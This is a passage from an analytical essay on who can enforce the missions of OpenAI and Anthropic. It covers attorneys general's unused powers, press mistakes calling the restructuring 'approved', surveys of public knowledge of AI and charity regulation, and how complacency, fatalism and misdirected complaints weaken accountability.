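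Critics can point to Musk, a rival with a grievance who lost a three-week trial against OpenAI that did not settle the dispute over its mission. A trustee or director would be better informed, but would still have to prove that the directors had done wrong. The investors in MPower, the student lender, easily met the ownership requirement and still lost. Without a clearer duty, allowing more plaintiffs might mainly lead to more failed lawsuits, though those suits could still uncover useful evidence.

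### Better use of existing powers

The attorneys general could do much of this work now. California could ask for the safety committee's records, compare them with its contract and hold the meetings the memorandum already provides for. It could also ask OpenAI to amend the memorandum to have the Foundation pay for year-round experts as well as reviews of major changes. The FTC could order AI companies to explain how their safety committees work and could publish their answers.

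Not For Private Gain lists what OpenAI should include in its first yearly report on its mission, which the memorandum required within about a year of the restructuring. The list includes when the safety committee has used its powers, who works for it, how it hears about incidents and whether its contract will survive a stock market listing. Aguilar and Bracy want the SEC to look into the Foundation's special voting shares, and neither this nor the disclosures would need a new law.

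The reply is that officials have had these powers for some time and have rarely used them on governance. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reports that when Bonta and Jennings accepted the restructuring, Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said they "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal". Toberoff was speaking for a rival, and the deal did preserve the Foundation's control. But the agreement's value depends on whether officials check that OpenAI follows it, and the public cannot see whether they do.

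Better enforcement of OpenAI's agreements would also not help enforcement at Anthropic, where someone with rights under the trust agreement would still have to sue to make the trustees do their job. Delaware could change that with a short amendment letting its attorney general enforce purpose trusts that control large companies, even if the trusts are not charities. This would be a small extension of the office's existing oversight of OpenAI's charity, the Foundation, but it would add to the office's workload.

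## What people believe about who is in charge

Most of the powers over OpenAI and Anthropic go unused until someone, such as a stockholder, a campaign group or an employee with evidence, pushes for their use. Whoever does so has to know which body can act. Journalists, academics and advocates have all published mistakes about this, but hardly anyone has measured how many people share them.

### Mistakes in print

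In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware only agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, but several outlets have written that the states approved it. The title of California's agreement refers to "Conditions of Non-Objection", yet LAist reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, "signed off on the transformation". The summary of Baker's article on Delaware's subpoena begins "A year after approving". *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* says the company "needed California's and Delaware's approvals".

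The loose wording is partly excusable. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made half of a $40 billion investment depend on the restructuring, according to the last of these articles, so OpenAI could hardly have gone ahead if either state had sued. But readers told that a state approved the plan may think officials judged it lawful and will be accountable if it fails.

After the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) opened by reporting that the jury had "cleared" OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and explained only further down that the jurors found Musk had brought his claims too late. Ian Murray and Alexandra Andhov, two law professors whose article the University of Western Australia republished, called the verdict "a statement about timing, not purpose". The public can learn even less about safety from the verdict,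 because Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence on AI safety and refused to let the lawyers respond to jurors' questions about it.

Sputnik's *Anthropic Files Application for IPO* (2026) described Anthropic's filing for its share offering as a "request" to the SEC, as if the agency could grant or refuse it. Anthropic's own announcement (2026) said the company had filed a registration statement that had "not yet become effective". The confusion is understandable, because a company cannot sell the shares until the statement takes effect. But the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) warns that it is a crime to claim that the SEC has approved the shares or vouched for the prospectus.

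Some writers overstate the duties of a public benefit corporation (PBC), and others understate them. Murray and Andhov wrote that OpenAI Group is "required to advance its stated mission", and the *OpenAI Report Card* says the law requires OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profits. That is true of the Foundation and of the Group's safety decisions, but only the balancing duty applies to the rest of the Group's business. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the state legislature, understated the duties when it wrote that such companies "are allowed to pursue" a public benefit, because directors of a Delaware PBC must at least weigh that benefit.

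The Legislative Analyst reviewed a proposed ballot initiative whose sponsors wanted a seven-member state commission to approve AI companies' plans for serving the public, with penalties starting at 5 percent of a company's yearly revenue. They also wanted to let a broad group of individuals sue. Nobody has either power over a PBC's mission today.

The IRS checks only whether a charity meets the conditions of its tax exemption, not whether it achieves its mission. People could easily assume otherwise from the words "tax-exempt charity", though it is harder to find anyone saying so in print. Similarly, the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, explained in *Measuring public trust in charities* (2026), "We don't license or inspect charities".

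The opposite mistake is to think that nobody can act. Murray and Andhov came close to it when they wrote that, at least in law, the verdict had "deferred indefinitely" the question of whom OpenAI serves. One donor's case had failed, but California can probably still bring its own. Public authorities also acted on other matters. Stan reported an investigation by 42 attorneys general less than a month after the verdict, and the California Department of Justice sued both the Foundation and the Group in November. Neither action would settle whom OpenAI serves, but both show that public authorities can act against the company.

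Some disagreements about authority are open legal questions rather than mistakes, such as how far California's law reaches into a Delaware charity.

These few phrases cannot show that misconceptions are widespread. They come from articles that mostly describe events accurately, and many readers probably draw no legal conclusion from the word "approved".

### What surveys have measured

No published survey appears to have asked Americans which body can act if an AI company's directors abandon its mission. The nearest questions are about AI law in general, confidence in the government, and the regulation of charities.

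*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted around the end of 2024. Of those surveyed, 83 percent did not know of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. In the United States, fewer than 17 percent knew of one. Americans who knew of none were nearly right about the federal government, since Congress had passed no general AI law, but some states did have AI laws.

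The researchers also asked whether people agreed with four statements about existing rules, including "There are enough safeguards to make me feel comfortable". About 29 percent of Americans agreed with that one. Fewer than 17 percent knew of any rules, so some of the people who felt protected must not have known of any.

American polls mostly ask whether people trust the government or what it should do. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked adults how much confidence they had in the government "to regulate use of AI effectively", and *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans. According to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, majorities of every age group and education level shared that doubt. For Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*,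 pollsters asked 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026 who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. People could answer all these questions without knowing who has the final say now.

The Charity Commission's *Public Trust in Charities 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 4,681 people, in which 48 percent said they had heard of the Commission and only 20 percent felt they had known it well before the survey. People in focus groups generally understood that the Commission oversees charities, but not how often it checks them or whether it checks all of them. Several wanted it to prevent new charities from duplicating old ones, which is beyond its powers.

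The best American evidence comes from a poll of about 1,300 people that Indiana University's school of philanthropy ran in the summer of 2022, described in NonProfit PRO's *What Americans Think About Nonprofits, Per New Study*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Americans Know Little About Charities* reports that nearly 85 percent did not know that foundations must pay out 5 percent of their assets each year. A third thought the minimum was above 20 percent. The OpenAI Foundation has no minimum because it is a public charity, so anyone who applied that belief to it would be even further off.

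These results make it very likely that few Americans could name the bodies with authority over OpenAI's directors. But the surveys mostly measure ignorance rather than false beliefs, and the two could have different effects.

### Complacency

People who think an official is already watching an AI company may see no need to ask for more oversight. This would weaken accountability only if people overestimated the existing oversight and demanded less because of it, and if officials or directors did less as a result.

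Officials' statements encourage the belief that the state is in charge. When the restructuring closed, Bonta said in a California Department of Justice statement that his office had secured concessions that "ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose" and that safety "will be prioritized". The California memorandum provides for no fines and no monitor, so it cannot ensure either.

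The strongest evidence that reassurance lowers demand for regulation comes from environmental policy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on voters, activists and government officials. All three groups were less inclined to seek strict regulation when companies joined voluntary environmental programmes, even fairly modest ones, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The White House safety accord of September 2026 might have a similar effect. But the experiments concerned companies' promises, not supervision by a public body, and they measured what people wanted rather than what they then did.

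The Charity Commission's survey concerns a public regulator. After reading a description of the regulator's role, half the respondents said they were more likely to support charities. The survey had no comparison group that read something else, so some people may have given the answer the question invited. Of the people who had donated, 27 percent said one reason was that they knew the charity was registered. This is a sensible reason if they correctly understand what registration means.

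*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 American survey and found that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions on AI. A later study of seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. Trusting a company is also different from believing that somebody supervises it. A person might distrust OpenAI and still feel safe because they think California keeps it under control.

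Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by telling some people that OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, telling others that it has no duty to do so, and asking both groups whether the state should do more. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) used a similar design, telling some respondents that a company had safeguards against suffering in its AI systems and others that it had none. Nobody appears to have tried this on the governance of AI companies.

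The people who follow OpenAI most closely kept scrutinizing it after the restructuring. Within seven months, EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to revisit his agreement, and advocates graded the company a year after the deal. If the deal reassured anyone into paying less attention, it was more likely legislators, donors and others who read only a headline about it.

### Fatalism

Someone who believes that no one can enforce these duties has little reason to complain, sue or vote on the issue. Officials who hear no complaints may then conclude that nobody cares and do less to enforce them.

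Polls support only the first part of this argument. Many Americans doubt that the government will regulate AI well, but doubting an agency's competence is different from thinking that it has no legal power. They also do not seem to have given up on government. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, majorities across the political spectrum said the government had done too little about AI (sample and dates from The Brighter Side of News, *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*). *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported that 77 percent of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI.

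In the 2023 survey, people who trusted the government more were also more in favour of regulating AI. This offers some support for fatalism, since people who distrust the government may ask less of it. But they may also oppose regulation because they fear what the government would do with the power, rather than from fatalism. The seven-country study found no link between trust in government and support for regulation.

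Answering a poll requires no money and little effort, so polls are a poor test of whether people give up. Fatalism would do more harm among people who have to spend money or risk a job to act. An investor will not gather enough Anthropic shares for a balancing suit if everyone says such suits are hopeless. But calling them hopeless is a reasonable judgment about Delaware law.

Civic groups that did not give up have a fairly encouraging record. According to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, more than 50 organisations backed the April 2025 petition to Bonta, which sought to protect up to $300 billion of charitable assets. OpenAI dropped the central part of its plan the next month. Both states were already investigating, so the petition may not have changed the outcome, but it at least gave a detailed legal argument to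 an official who could act on it.

### Complaints to the wrong office

Suppose an OpenAI employee learns that the Foundation's safety committee has not met for six months. The employee believes that the IRS checks whether charities pursue their missions, so they send it a complaint, but they never learn whether it did anything. Complaining to the FTC or the SEC would probably not help either. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could demand the committee's records, but they may never hear about the complaint.

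The employee has lost time and might take the silence to mean that nothing was wrong. California would still have years to bring a charity case, but a safety committee that does not meet is a more urgent problem than a misused donation.

Nobody knows how often people complain to the wrong agency, because agencies do not publish counts of misdirected complaints. Organised campaigners have mostly written to the right offices, even when they misdescribed what those offices could do. Public Citizen urged Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, to "reject" OpenAI's plan, as if they had formal power to approve it. The mistake did no harm, because both could have opposed the plan in court.

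People without lawyers are at greater risk of complaining to the wrong office. The simplest remedy is better referral. An agency that receives a complaint about a charity's mission could tell the sender which state office handles it, without revealing anything about its own inquiries.

### Whether it matters when a few officials decide

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think it unimportant. Jennings and Bonta know what their offices can do, and their staff can look up the rest. Even if many voters wrongly believe that California approved the restructuring, that does not change the ten-year limit or the wording of the memorandum. On this view, the weak points are the law and the budgets, which public education would not fix.

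This argument is persuasive about what officials can do, but less so about what they choose to do. Voters elect the attorneys general of both states, and a group linked to the AI industry ran a burst of advertising in Delaware's primary. Officials can also be lulled like anyone else, as they were in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues. They also depend on others for information. Jennings opened her review of OpenAI in 2024 after reading news reports, so what journalists understand can determine what an attorney general investigates.

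Mistaken beliefs about who is in charge probably matter most among a few thousand people: employees who see a safety committee fail, fund managers with enough stock to sue, reporters who cover the companies, and legislators who might change the law. National polls provide almost no information about what these people believe. A survey asking AI companies' employees where they would report a breach of their company's mission would be small and cheap, and more useful than another poll on whether Americans want AI regulated.
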